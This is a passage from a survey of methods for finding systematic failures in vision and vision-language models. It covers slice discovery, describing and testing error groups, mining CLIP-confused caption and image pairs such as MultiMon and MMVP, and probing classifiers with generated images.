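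Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show the effect in a language model's answers to questions about long documents. In one part of the data, error rates differed by at least ten percentage points for 20 of 34 candidate properties. The team then shuffled the properties among the questions to estimate how large a difference chance could produce, and only one property still stood out. Its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on held-back questions.

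However, splitting the data makes real gaps harder to confirm. In simulations with 55 to 80 questions in each part, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points in less than 10% of runs. It confirmed gaps in 80% of runs only when they were about 36 to 47 points, depending on the setup. With so little data, a search that confirms nothing is weak evidence that a model has no systematic failures.

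Statistical corrections for the number of slices tested can also help. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares three such corrections on census data. *SubROC* (2025) combines a correction with a data split. It searches for subgroups in one part of the data, then uses the other part to compare each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. Few of the image pipelines described so far include comparable safeguards.

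### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

SpotCheck's planted failures are unnatural, because real training sets rarely have every image of one kind mislabelled and real models rarely get nearly all of them wrong. Plumb and colleagues tried gentler methods on 50 models. Mislabelling half of the images in the chosen groups produced the intended failures in 36 models, and mislabelling 30% did so in only five. Leaving the groups out of training never produced them, probably because the drawings are so simple that the network could generalise to the missing combinations from the others. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether failures planted by mislabelling differ from natural ones.

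Their main defence is that the photographs showed the same trends as the drawings, with methods doing worse when there were more failures and when the failures were more specific. This is good evidence about what makes discovery difficult, but the photographs also had mislabelled training images, so it doesn't settle whether natural failures behave the same way. Domino's benchmark is more realistic in this respect because it uses rare cases and misleading associations, which cause failures in practice.

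Yu and colleagues object that every planted slice depends on existing labels. A benchmark built from 40 labelled attributes of faces can't test whether a method would find a weakness involving any other attribute. They propose a measure of coherence that needs no labels. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and counts how many links per image stay inside the group. On Domino's benchmark, it ranked four methods in nearly the same order as precision did. But they designed their own method to maximise this measure, and a group that the embedding represents poorly will score badly even if the failure is real. The measure also doesn't give the total number of failures, so it can't replace a test of coverage.

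Another response is to start from natural errors. Zhang and colleagues built their 42-slice test set from the mistakes of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, on more than 12,000 photographs. Three experienced researchers defined the slices, and annotators found the images that belonged to each. The team then replaced every wrong prediction outside the slices with the correct answer. On the detection slices, their method reached a precision of 0.73 in the top ten, against 0.63 for the comparison method. The failures are real, but the list is complete only because the team corrected all the others, which also removed much of the noise that makes the search difficult on a real model.

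*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) evaluates proposed failures without a list of known failures. It tests each proposal, such as trouble with stop signs in snow, on up to 40 new images that fit the description. The proposal counts as correct if the model's accuracy on these images is lower than on the whole class by more than a chosen margin, such as 20 percentage points. This works for natural failures and doesn't require existing labels for the property. However, it measures only precision, because it can't test failures that haven't been proposed.

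## Putting error groups into words, and what people make of the descriptions

A slice discovery method returns a group of images, but a developer can do little with the group until someone describes what the images have in common. If the description is "stop signs in snow", the maker of a self-driving car can photograph more snowy roads or hold back the new model in regions where it snows. Johnson and colleagues point out that acting on a wrong description can waste this effort and may even make the model worse on other images.

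### Matching a group to a bank of phrases

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to name its groups as well as find them. CLIP places images and texts in one embedding space, so Domino can look for the phrase that lies closest to a group of photographs. It first averages the embeddings of the group's images. For a group of birds at night, the phrase nearest to this average would probably be "bird", which the developer already knows from the label. Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which should leave only what sets these birds apart from others. It then chooses the phrase

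$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t}\; g(t)\cdot\big(\bar z_{\text{group}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}\big)$$

where $g(t)$ is the embedding of phrase $t$ and the two $\bar z$ terms are the averages.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on natural images with planted slices, using a bank of thousands of phrases. Domino's first choice was the slice's name or a synonym in 41.0% of tests with correlation slices, 39.0% with noisy-label slices and 34.7% with rare slices. The name or a synonym was among its top ten choices in 55.4%, 48.7% and 57.4% of these tests, respectively. A user who reads ten suggestions therefore has about an even chance of seeing a correct one, and must still work out which one it is. Domino also can only return phrases that are already in the bank.

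### Summarising descriptions of single errors

A language model can write a description without a fixed list of phrases. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors, which mark each object they find with a box. For each error, a VLM answers set questions about the marked area and its surroundings, such as what the weather is like and whether anything blocks the view. A language model then asks up to ten follow-up questions and writes an explanation of the error. To describe a whole group, the system selects the most typical explanations and the language model summarises them.

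Yan and colleagues don't report how often the summaries are right. Six engineers who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried the system and mostly liked it, but two found that explanations could be superficial. One of the worst-rated summaries was about a dog detector that had often marked only part of the dog. Most of the individual explanations mentioned this, along with towels, couches and pillows nearby. The summary wrongly combined these facts into a claim that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of the dog. In another group, the chairs were very small in the picture, but the summary attributed the errors to confusion with things like fabric and wigs.

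An accurate summary of errors may describe something just as common among the correct answers. If most photographs of cars show a street, most of those the model gets wrong will show one too. Errors can also come from something missing in the images. *LADDER* (2024) defines an error slice by a missing attribute, as with patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest tube. A captioner is unlikely to mention the missing tube unless it can compare the X-ray with others.

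### Comparing errors with correct answers

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, a system that describes how one set of images differs from another. To look for failures, a developer can give it the images a model got wrong as set A and the images the model got right as set B.

VisDiff samples 20 images from each set and captions them, and GPT-4 then suggests ten properties that seem more common in A. The system does this three times with different samples. Properties that GPT-4 infers from so few captions may not hold in general, so VisDiff checks each one against all the images. It calculates the CLIP similarity $v(x,y)$ between every image $x$ and every suggested property $y$, and ranks the properties by

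$$\text{AUROC}(y) = P\big(v(x_A,y) > v(x_B,y)\big)$$

This is the chance that a random image from A fits the property better than a random image from B, ignoring ties. A value of 0.5 means the property doesn't separate the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. VisDiff also drops properties whose scores don't differ significantly between the sets.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. For 150 of these pairs, GPT-4 wrote two contrasting sentences and the team collected 100 images for each sentence from a web search. In an easy pair, one set might show dogs in a park and the other cats in a park. In a hard pair, one might show people doing yoga in the mountains and the other people meditating there. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving half credit for a partial match. VisDiff's top suggestion scored 88% on easy pairs, 75% on medium ones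 and 61% on hard ones. The best of its top five suggestions scored 99%, 86% and 80%. Without the ranking step, the scores on hard pairs fell to 54% for the top suggestion and 68% for the best of the top five. People who looked at the image sets wrote down the intended difference 76% of the time.

These scores are much higher than Domino's, but the task is easier in that every image in a set has the property in question. A model's errors are rarely so uniform. When the team swapped 30% of the images between the two sets of each hard pair, the score for the top suggestion fell from 63% to 49%.

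The team also applied VisDiff to the errors of two standard classifiers on ImageNet, and one of the top results was "people interacting with objects". To check this, they used an object detector to find images with people. One classifier was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of those without, and the other on 68.8% and 72.3%. The weakness seems real, but the gap is far below the 20 percentage points that some studies require.

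Bayes' rule shows how a weak pattern can look important. For any description $d$,

$$\frac{P(\text{error}\mid d)}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{P(d\mid \text{error})}{P(d)}$$

The left side is the error rate on images that fit the description, divided by the overall error rate. The right side is the share of errors that fit the description, divided by the share of all images that fit it. Suppose half of all images show people, and a classifier is right on 67% of these and 70% of the rest. People then appear in 52% of the errors. Someone who looked only at the errors would see people in most of them and might well blame their presence for the errors, although people appear in 50% of all images.

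### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. Their 15 participants were students with intermediate knowledge of machine learning or computer vision. The model recognised objects in COCO photographs and had no planted errors. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the team took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, the clustering method by Plumb and colleagues. As a baseline, they added four random selections of images per object in which the model had missed that object. Each participant described 12 of the resulting 60 slices, which gave three descriptions per slice and 180 failure hypotheses in total.

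Participants first saw 40 random photographs of the object, then the 20 most typical images of a slice, with the model's misses outlined in red. They didn't know which method had produced the slice. They wrote one description that fit as many of the 20 images as possible, marked the images that fit it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the photographs of the object by similarity to the description. They selected up to 40 matching photographs from the top 80, and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The test photographs came from the same set that the algorithms had searched, so some of the displayed images could reappear in the test, which would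 favour the hypotheses.

For 44 hypotheses, the team found fewer than 15 fitting images and left them out. Of the other 136, 70 were correct, or 51%. The team also tried two other ways of choosing the images, and the results changed considerably:

| Source of the slices | CLIP sample compared with typical images of the object | CLIP sample compared with all images of the object | Contrastive sample compared with all images of the object |
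|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The results vary because CLIP tends to favour clear, typical views. The model recognised 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all broccoli images. The main test, in the first column of figures, reduces this bias by using CLIP to choose both samples. Comparing a CLIP sample with all images of the object makes the hypotheses look worse, because the sample is probably easier to recognise than average. The contrastive sample contains images that fit the full description better than they fit the object's name alone. For "a giraffe and a zebra", this avoids images that rank highly just because they show a giraffe clearly. The contrastive sample includes more images that fit the description, but they also seem to be harder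 to recognise.

The three sources rank in the same order in every test, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant each time, while PlaneSpot's was not. People also formed a fair number of correct hypotheses from random errors, so a slice discovery method shouldn't get credit for every correct hypothesis people form from its slices.

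### When a good description is a false hypothesis

Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many images in a slice fit a hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot slices that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from those slices.

The main reason is probably that a slice need not be a fair sample of the images that fit its description, as in the earlier example of a method that returned only the missed zebras. Johnson and colleagues explain that the methods search for groups with many errors, so they tend to pick out the errors within a kind of image and leave out the correct answers. As a result, the description may not name a weakness. If the model misses one in ten giraffes that people are feeding, "people feeding a giraffe" can describe every image in a slice of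 those misses, although the model recognizes 90% of such giraffes and only 83% of giraffes in general.

People also disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants agreed on only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including a PlaneSpot slice for which they all wrote that the model fails on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three hypotheses were different. A team could treat the different descriptions as separate hypotheses and test each one.

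Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers at a technology company for *VibE* and found that they seldom checked their hypotheses about what caused a model's errors before changing the model or the data. One engineer had looked at images in which a food detector located burgers poorly. All the images had other dishes in the background, and it was unclear whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that suggests possible causes and lets engineers search for images that show them. They evaluated it through case studies and expert interviews, which are better evidence of whether engineers find the tool useful than of whether their conclusions are correct.

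### From a description back to a complete slice

A fair test needs images that fit the description whether or not the model got them right. The search function in Yan and colleagues' system doesn't ensure this, because it searches only explanations of errors and adds correct detections only if their embeddings lie close to those errors. One engineer suspected that snow caused problems for a car detector and searched for cars in snowy weather. The resulting group contained five false detections and eight missed cars. Only 38% of the detections in the group were correct, and the detector had found only 27% of the cars, compared with about 80% and 78% over the whole validation set. These percentages imply that the group included just three correct detections. If the detector had found many other cars in snow, the search could easily have left them out, so the figures don't show that snow is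 a problem.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, which builds a complete slice from a description. It works on text, but the same idea applies to images. The user enters a criterion such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this text related to Muslims?" A strong language model can answer the question for a few texts, which a cheaper model then uses as examples when answering it for the whole dataset. The texts with the answer "yes" form the slice. Since the question doesn't depend on whether the tested model was right, the slice should include the model's successes as well as its errors.

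Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average was 71.6% for the best fully automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. The automatic version identified all seven slices on which the models under test did significantly worse than average. It also wrongly flagged one other slice, comments about gay people, as a weakness of a hate speech classifier. The classifier was right on 70.6% of such comments, slightly above its overall accuracy, but on only 63.8% of the comments that SemSlicer put in that slice. Mistakes about which texts belong in a slice can therefore make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have.

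Producing a slice from 6,000 texts took about 13.5 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators. The low cost also makes it practical to correct a badly worded hypothesis. In a case study, a researcher used the criterion "gender" and got many texts that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about imbalances of power, and agreed with most of the results after Yang and colleagues changed the criterion.

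Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to objects in images. To measure how well a marked object fits a description, their system compares the scores $z$ that a VLM gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the system keeps a hypothesis only if errors rise as the result rises. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, even though such cars seem obviously hard for a detector.

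With a test like this, a hypothesis doesn't have to come from a group of errors. Zhang and colleagues had a language model suggest difficulties from a short description of the task, without seeing any images. On their detection benchmark, these suggestions alone reached a precision of 0.62 in the top ten, compared with 0.21 for hypotheses based on captions and 0.73 for both together. But experts had defined the benchmark's slices by looking for recognisable patterns, so it may favour the kinds of difficulty that people often write about.

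## Failures mined by comparing embeddings in shared encoders

One way to find failures beyond these familiar ones is to give the language model evidence about the encoder. MultiMon, the system behind the bookshelf example, starts from pairs of different captions that have nearly the same CLIP embedding. Since many image generators use CLIP's text encoder, one search of the encoder can reveal weaknesses in all of them.

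### Finding errors without labels or images

The search relies on erroneous agreement, which a researcher can recognise without labels. If a generator draws the same picture for "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat", the picture must be wrong for at least one of the captions.

The argument also works without drawing anything. Let $f(x)$ be CLIP's embedding of caption $x$, let $G$ be the process that turns an embedding into a picture, and let $C(x)$ be the set of pictures that fit the caption. If $f(x)=f(x')$ and $C(x)\cap C(x')=\varnothing$, then

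$$G(f(x))\notin C(x)\quad\text{or}\quad G(f(x'))\notin C(x')$$

because, with the same random starting point, the same embedding gives the same picture. Skipping the drawing saves a lot of time, since some of the systems that Tong and colleagues tested needed more than a minute per output.

Real captions meet these two conditions only approximately. Their embeddings are close but not identical, so a generator could in principle use the small difference. Captions with different meanings can also fit the same picture. For example, "a dog in a park" and "a brown dog in a park" both fit a photograph of a brown dog in a park. For *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), two people judged 500 image-caption pairs, most with a substituted caption. The share of substitutes that were wrong for the image varied with the similarity score used to select them.

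MultiMon uses a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, to judge whether two captions differ in meaning. With $g$ for this reference encoder, the selection rule is

$$\max_{x,\,x'}\ \cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos\big(g(x),g(x')\big)<0.7$$

and the system keeps the 150 pairs with the highest values. A pair with a CLIP similarity of 0.97 and a reference similarity of 0.65 therefore ranks above one with 0.95 and 0.30. A pair with 0.99 and 0.85 drops out, however different its captions really are.

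Tong and colleagues searched 616,767 captions from COCO and 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The COCO captions form about 190 billion pairs, but CLIP has to embed each caption only once. The search found about 2.1 million candidate pairs in COCO and 33,922 in SNLI. The language model's prompt had room for only the 150 most extreme pairs, about one in 14,000 of the COCO candidates, so the method cannot identify a pattern that is missing from those pairs.

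### From mined pairs to named failures

The language model is prompted for general types of failure that are specific enough for someone to write new examples, and for differences that would be visible in a picture. Over three attempts on each collection, GPT-4 named 14 systematic failures, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named eight. The failure about past, present and future events came only from COCO, and the one about numbers came only from SNLI.

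To test each description, GPT-4 used it to write 82 new pairs of captions. A pair counted as a success if the CLIP similarity between its captions was above 0.88. The success rate averaged 71% across the 14 failures GPT-4 had described. It was 100% for negation and 89.6% for spatial relations, but only 35.3% for differences in attributes such as colour or size, and just one of the 82 pairs succeeded for homonyms. Eleven of the 14 had a rate of at least 50%, although the paper's text gives the number as 12. Not all 14 are therefore confirmed failures. Some also overlap, such as negation and the failure to tell presence from absence ("a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds").

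A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the description is wrong. Tong and colleagues gave seven of GPT-4's descriptions to three language models and compared the pairs they wrote:

| Failure described by GPT-4 | Pairs written by GPT-4 | Pairs written by Claude | Pairs written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Past, present and future | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
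| Quantifiers ("few", "many") | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Swapped roles ("a spider catching a fly") | 91.5% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Presence and absence | 91.5% | 90.2% | 11.4% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0% |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 100% | 80.3% |

All three columns used the same encoder and descriptions. CLIP's trouble with quantifiers looks almost total when GPT-4 writes the test and nonexistent when GPT-3.5 does. A developer who saw only the last column would probably have dismissed a real failure.

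To check whether GPT-4 needed the mined pairs to name the failures, Tong and colleagues removed them from the prompt. GPT-4 then named only two of the 14 failures, homonyms and subtle differences. The success rate for those two averaged 29.3%, compared with 43.9% for the same two in the full system. Most of the benefit thus came from the 12 failures that GPT-4 didn't name on its own.

This is good evidence that the mined pairs directed GPT-4 to weaknesses of this encoder, but it doesn't show that those weaknesses were unknown. Tong and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks had already shown CLIP ignoring word order. A current language model has probably learned about CLIP's weaknesses from published papers, including theirs, so the same test might well give a different result today.

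A developer can also steer the search towards one application. For self-driving cars, GPT-3.5 selected the mined pairs whose difference would matter to such a car. GPT-4 then named five failures, such as confusing a car that follows a truck closely with one that keeps a safe distance. New pairs written from these failures had an average success rate of 87.5%, and 98.5% of them were relevant. But GPT-3.5 both selected the original pairs and judged relevance, so the 98.5% is less impressive than it looks. In a harder test, GPT-4 applied the 14 general failures to Pokémon Go, a game that came out after both caption collections, and the success rate was still 66.9%.

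### What the success rate measures

Success depends on the same similarity that MultiMon used to select the original pairs. The test can catch a vague or mistaken description, which would lead to new pairs that CLIP can tell apart. But it doesn't check whether CLIP is wrong to embed a pair similarly. Tong and colleagues didn't apply the DistilRoBERTa limit to the new pairs, so two paraphrases would count as a success. One of the 14 failures is "near synonyms", with a success rate of 65.9%, although an encoder ought to place most near synonyms close together.

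To test caption pairs without relying on CLIP's similarity, Tong and colleagues generated images from the captions. They used 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that started with random COCO captions but was otherwise the same. For each pair, they picked one of four generators at random (Midjourney 5.1 or one of three versions of Stable Diffusion). Two of the authors, who didn't know which system a pair came from, judged whether each image fitted the first caption, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its images fitted the wrong caption or neither. The failure rate was 80% for MultiMon and 20.5% for the baseline. Some of MultiMon's captions also caused errors in video and 3D generators and in systems with other text encoders.

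If the pictures gave no clue and the annotators guessed between the two captions, they would get both pictures right a quarter of the time, so 75% of pairs would count as failures. A rate of 80% is roughly what one would expect from generators that ignore the difference between the captions. However, two captions that fit the same pictures would also produce a failure rate of 75%, even if the generator worked correctly. The annotators put about 9% of MultiMon's pairs in this category. Even if all of these counted as failures, 71 of the other 91 pairs failed, or 78%, so the main result holds.

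The labelled pictures only partly make up for the circular score. The 100 pairs are spread over 14 failures, and about seven pairs per failure is too few to show which failures lead to wrong pictures. Tong and colleagues also used these pictures to choose the threshold of 0.88, because the failure rate rose with CLIP similarity and jumped at that point. About 65% of pairs failed at 0.88, so a "success" just above the threshold still has roughly a one in three chance of producing two correct pictures. They didn't confirm the threshold on a separate set of pictures.

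Whether similar embeddings lead to similar outputs also depends on the system that uses them. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) examines a system that uses CLIP to pick the region of a photograph that best matches a phrase. The embeddings of "a person" and "a human" had a similarity of 0.94, yet the system picked different regions for the two phrases in 17% of photographs. Across all pairs of six phrases, similarity explained only 34% of the variation in disagreement. When two regions have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the phrase's embedding can reverse their order.

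### What the selection rule leaves out

A pair that both encoders confuse never reaches the language model. This is a serious problem because text encoders tend to have similar weaknesses. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) gives the example of "No meat" and "Meat included", which had similar embeddings because of the shared word. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), the text encoder E5 gave similarities above 0.95 to some statements and their negations, and to statements that differed only in a number. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings also exceed their limit of 0.7, which they set low to keep out duplicates.

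MultiMon still found both negation and numbers. The language model can name a pattern from a few examples, so only a few of the pattern's pairs need to fall below the limit. MultiMon misses a pattern only if the reference encoder confuses nearly all of its pairs, or if other patterns fill the 150 places.

Searching for erroneous agreement also misses mistakes when the outputs differ. For example, a generator that draws six fingers on every hand will draw different but incorrect pictures for "a waving man" and "a waving woman".

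The rule also favours some kinds of failure, because captions with very high CLIP similarity usually share most of their words and often differ only in one small word or the word order. *RePair* (2026) instead collects cases in which CLIP retrieves the wrong caption for a COCO image or the wrong image for a caption. Wrong objects were the most common error, at 44.0% and 48.3% of cases, respectively. Errors in counting (18.8% and 12.4%) and in relations between objects (12.1% and 15.8%) were much rarer. The two lists can both be right, since MultiMon's shows what CLIP misses when little else differs, while RePair's shows which mistakes are common in an ordinary search. MultiMon's list therefore doesn't rank failures by frequency.

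Some of MultiMon's patterns have theoretical support. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues from geometry that cosine similarity between single embeddings can't accurately represent negation, spatial relations, or which attribute belongs to which object. If so, these failures come from the way CLIP compares images and text, and more training data alone won't remove them.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

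*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to images. Many VLMs see pictures through CLIP's image encoder, so two photographs that look the same to CLIP may also confuse the VLM. The reference encoder is DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. From ImageNet and a collection of web images, the researchers selected pairs $(a,b)$ with

$$\cos_{\text{CLIP}}(a,b)>0.95\quad\text{and}\quad\cos_{\text{DINOv2}}(a,b)<0.6$$

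They call these CLIP-blind pairs. They then looked for a visible difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Both images in a pair have the same question and two answer options, but different correct answers. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. A model that can't tell the images apart and gives the same answer twice scores zero, so a score below 25% is a sign that a model has this problem. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which means they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, then the strongest model, got 38.7%. Swapping the order of the answer options raised its score only slightly, to 40.3%. Gemini was the only other VLM above 25%.

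These VLMs date from 2023. Newer ones interpret images much better but still make mistakes. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which uses different tasks, reports scores of 35.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the hardest of its three categories.

To name the patterns, the researchers gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options, without the images. It sorted them into nine groups:

- orientation and direction
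- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relations
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

The groups therefore reflect what the researchers noticed and could ask about. A difference that is hard to put into a question wouldn't appear.

The researchers also tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs from each group. The best model averaged 39.3%, and larger models did clearly better only in the colour and state groups. Each pair accounts for 6.7 percentage points of a group's score, so these scores are rough. Two versions of OpenAI's CLIP that differ mainly in image resolution scored 53.3% and 20.0% on colour. The comparison is also unfair to the original CLIP because, as *un²CLIP* (2025) notes, the researchers chose pairs that confuse that model.

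*Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes the VLMs' mistakes to CLIP partly because the same groups were hard for both. Across the nine groups, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, two VLMs known to use CLIP. With only nine points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.09 to 0.93. Google's Bard, whose encoder was not public, had a correlation of 0.79, so some of the agreement may arise because reading text or judging direction is hard for any vision model. A set of questions about random image pairs would have helped to separate these explanations, as the baseline did for MultiMon.

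### Other ways to mine image pairs

Later tests vary both how image pairs are mined and how questions are written. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) drops the second encoder. It takes pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and has people pick those that look clearly different. This can find pairs that the second encoder would miss, but it takes more human work.

In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) searched about 80,000 radiology images for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and at most 0.75 in DINOv2. GPT-4 read each pair's captions and wrote a question with a different answer for each image. Since GPT-4 might ask about something that isn't visible, a radiologist checked and revised the questions, and 176 pairs remained.

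Of 13 VLMs, only Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 29.5%, scored above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 18.8% and gave the same answer to both images in 75% of pairs. Three specialised medical models scored at most 5.7%, although their training data included these images. Mining combined with an expert check can produce a hard test in a field where mistakes have serious consequences.

The reference encoder also has weaknesses. *IsoCLIP* (2026) compared DINOv2 with a CLIP-type encoder on retrieving photographs of the same kind of bird or car. DINOv2 scored higher on birds (67.0 against 53.0) but far lower on cars (22.3 against 62.3). A search that relies on DINOv2 may therefore miss many pairs of cars that differ in important ways.

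DINOv2 may also register differences that don't matter. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compares image and caption similarities in COCO, using DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, for the images. For about 2% of pairs, the two similarities differed by more than 0.4. In one pair, both captions describe a small bird on a branch and have a similarity of 0.97, while the images have a similarity of −0.06. For most purposes, CLIP would be right to place these images close together.

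### Whether the missing detail is really lost

A similarity of 0.95 sounds like near identity, but it leaves room for a consistent difference. For two embeddings of length 1,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$$

so at a similarity of 0.95 they are 0.32 apart, almost a third of their own length. A system trained to read the right direction could separate them without difficulty.

VLMs also have access to more information than this one embedding. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested three VLMs that use CLIP's image encoder unchanged. On a version of MMVP adapted for matching images and captions, CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs correctly, while the VLMs matched between 30.7% and 50.0%. The gap was larger on a test of whether one object is to the left or right of another, where CLIP matched 1.9% of pairs correctly and LLaVA-1.5 matched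 93.2%.

One reason is that CLIP's encoder produces a vector for each of 576 image patches and one summary vector for the whole image. CLIP compares only the summary vectors, but these VLMs use the patch vectors. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector, it scored 8.7% on the left-right test, compared with 68.9% for a similar version that used the patch vectors.

But when Li and colleagues trained CLIP to use the patches, its score on this test rose only from 1.9% to 9.7%, and to 22.3% when they added information about each patch's position. They also converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that compares embeddings as CLIP does. It got 95.1% of the pairs right when it processed the question together with the image, but none without the question.

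This weakens the argument behind CLIP-blind pairs. Two images with nearly the same summary vector can have quite different patches, so a VLM won't necessarily give the same answer for both. The mined pairs are still good places to look for failures, since even 50% is far below human performance, but each pair is only a hypothesis about where a VLM fails until someone tests the VLM on it.

MultiMon has a similar gap because it compares one embedding per caption, while Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each token. The labelled pictures are therefore stronger evidence of failures than the similarity scores.

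Even the summary vector may contain the detail. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tests whether the image embeddings of several CLIP-type models distinguish left from right. The best direction within the space that captions occupy separated the two with scores between 0.69 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. In most of the models, the best of 22 pairs of real captions did no better than guessing, although in one model the best pair had a median score of 0.68. Where the captions failed, the image encoder had still recorded the positions, but along a direction that the captions didn't point in. A mined failure therefore doesn't show a developer which part of the model is at fault, and replacing the image encoder may be the wrong remedy.

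### From pairs to groups and combinations

A pair can be a fluke, and someone still has to work out which pairs belong together. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) looks for whole groups that one encoder treats as similar and another doesn't. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be tables of the similarities between all images under the two encoders. The method computes

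$$\Lambda=K_1-K_2$$

and finds its main eigenvectors, which pick out blocks of images with consistently large differences. Suppose three images have similarities of 0.95 under the first encoder and 0.5 under the second, and the encoders agree about a fourth. The leading eigenvector then has equal weights for the three images and zero for the fourth. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, also compare two encoders and display the differences as images, which a person can inspect without a language model to name them. Neither comparison shows which encoder is right, so a person still has to judge whether a group should be kept together or split.

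Embeddings may help predict failures on inputs that nobody has written yet. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each concept from examples of that concept alone, then measured the angles between these directions. When two directions were close, language models failed more often on tasks that combined the concepts, such as recalling a particular fact in a particular language. A developer could use these angles to choose which combinations to test first. Lu and colleagues tested the method only on text, so it is unclear whether the angles in an image encoder would predict which combinations of objects a VLM gets wrong.

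## Experiments on generated images

A developer who suspects that a classifier mistakes orange minivans in snowy forests for snowplows may not find any such photographs in a labelled collection. A text-to-image generator can produce hundreds of them. It also allows something close to a controlled experiment, because two descriptions can differ in a single word, whereas photographs of minivans in snow differ from photographs of minivans in cities in light, distance and much else. Each description produces a new picture, so the rest of the scene stays only roughly the same. Accidental differences average out over many pictures, but consistent side effects remain. If the generator draws smaller vans whenever there is snow, the experiment can't separate the effect of snow from the effect of size.

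### From mistakes to new descriptions

The pipeline by Wiles and colleagues, which found the flies on flowers, starts from the classifier's mistakes on images generated from a plain description, such as "a realistic photograph of a crayfish (crustacean)". It keeps only serious mistakes, in which none of the classifier's top three labels is correct or closely related to the correct one, so calling a crayfish a lobster doesn't count.

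The pipeline then sorts the misread pictures by the wrong label and can also group those that look alike. From the captioner's descriptions, it selects the sentences that best fit the whole group and joins them into one caption. The caption describes a failure if it raises the classifier's error rate on new pictures. With $f(x)$ for the classifier's label for picture $x$, $y$ for the true class and $z$ for the caption, this means

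$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big)$$

A similar comparison works for a specific wrong label. The pipeline then shortens the caption to the part that causes the errors, as with the flies.

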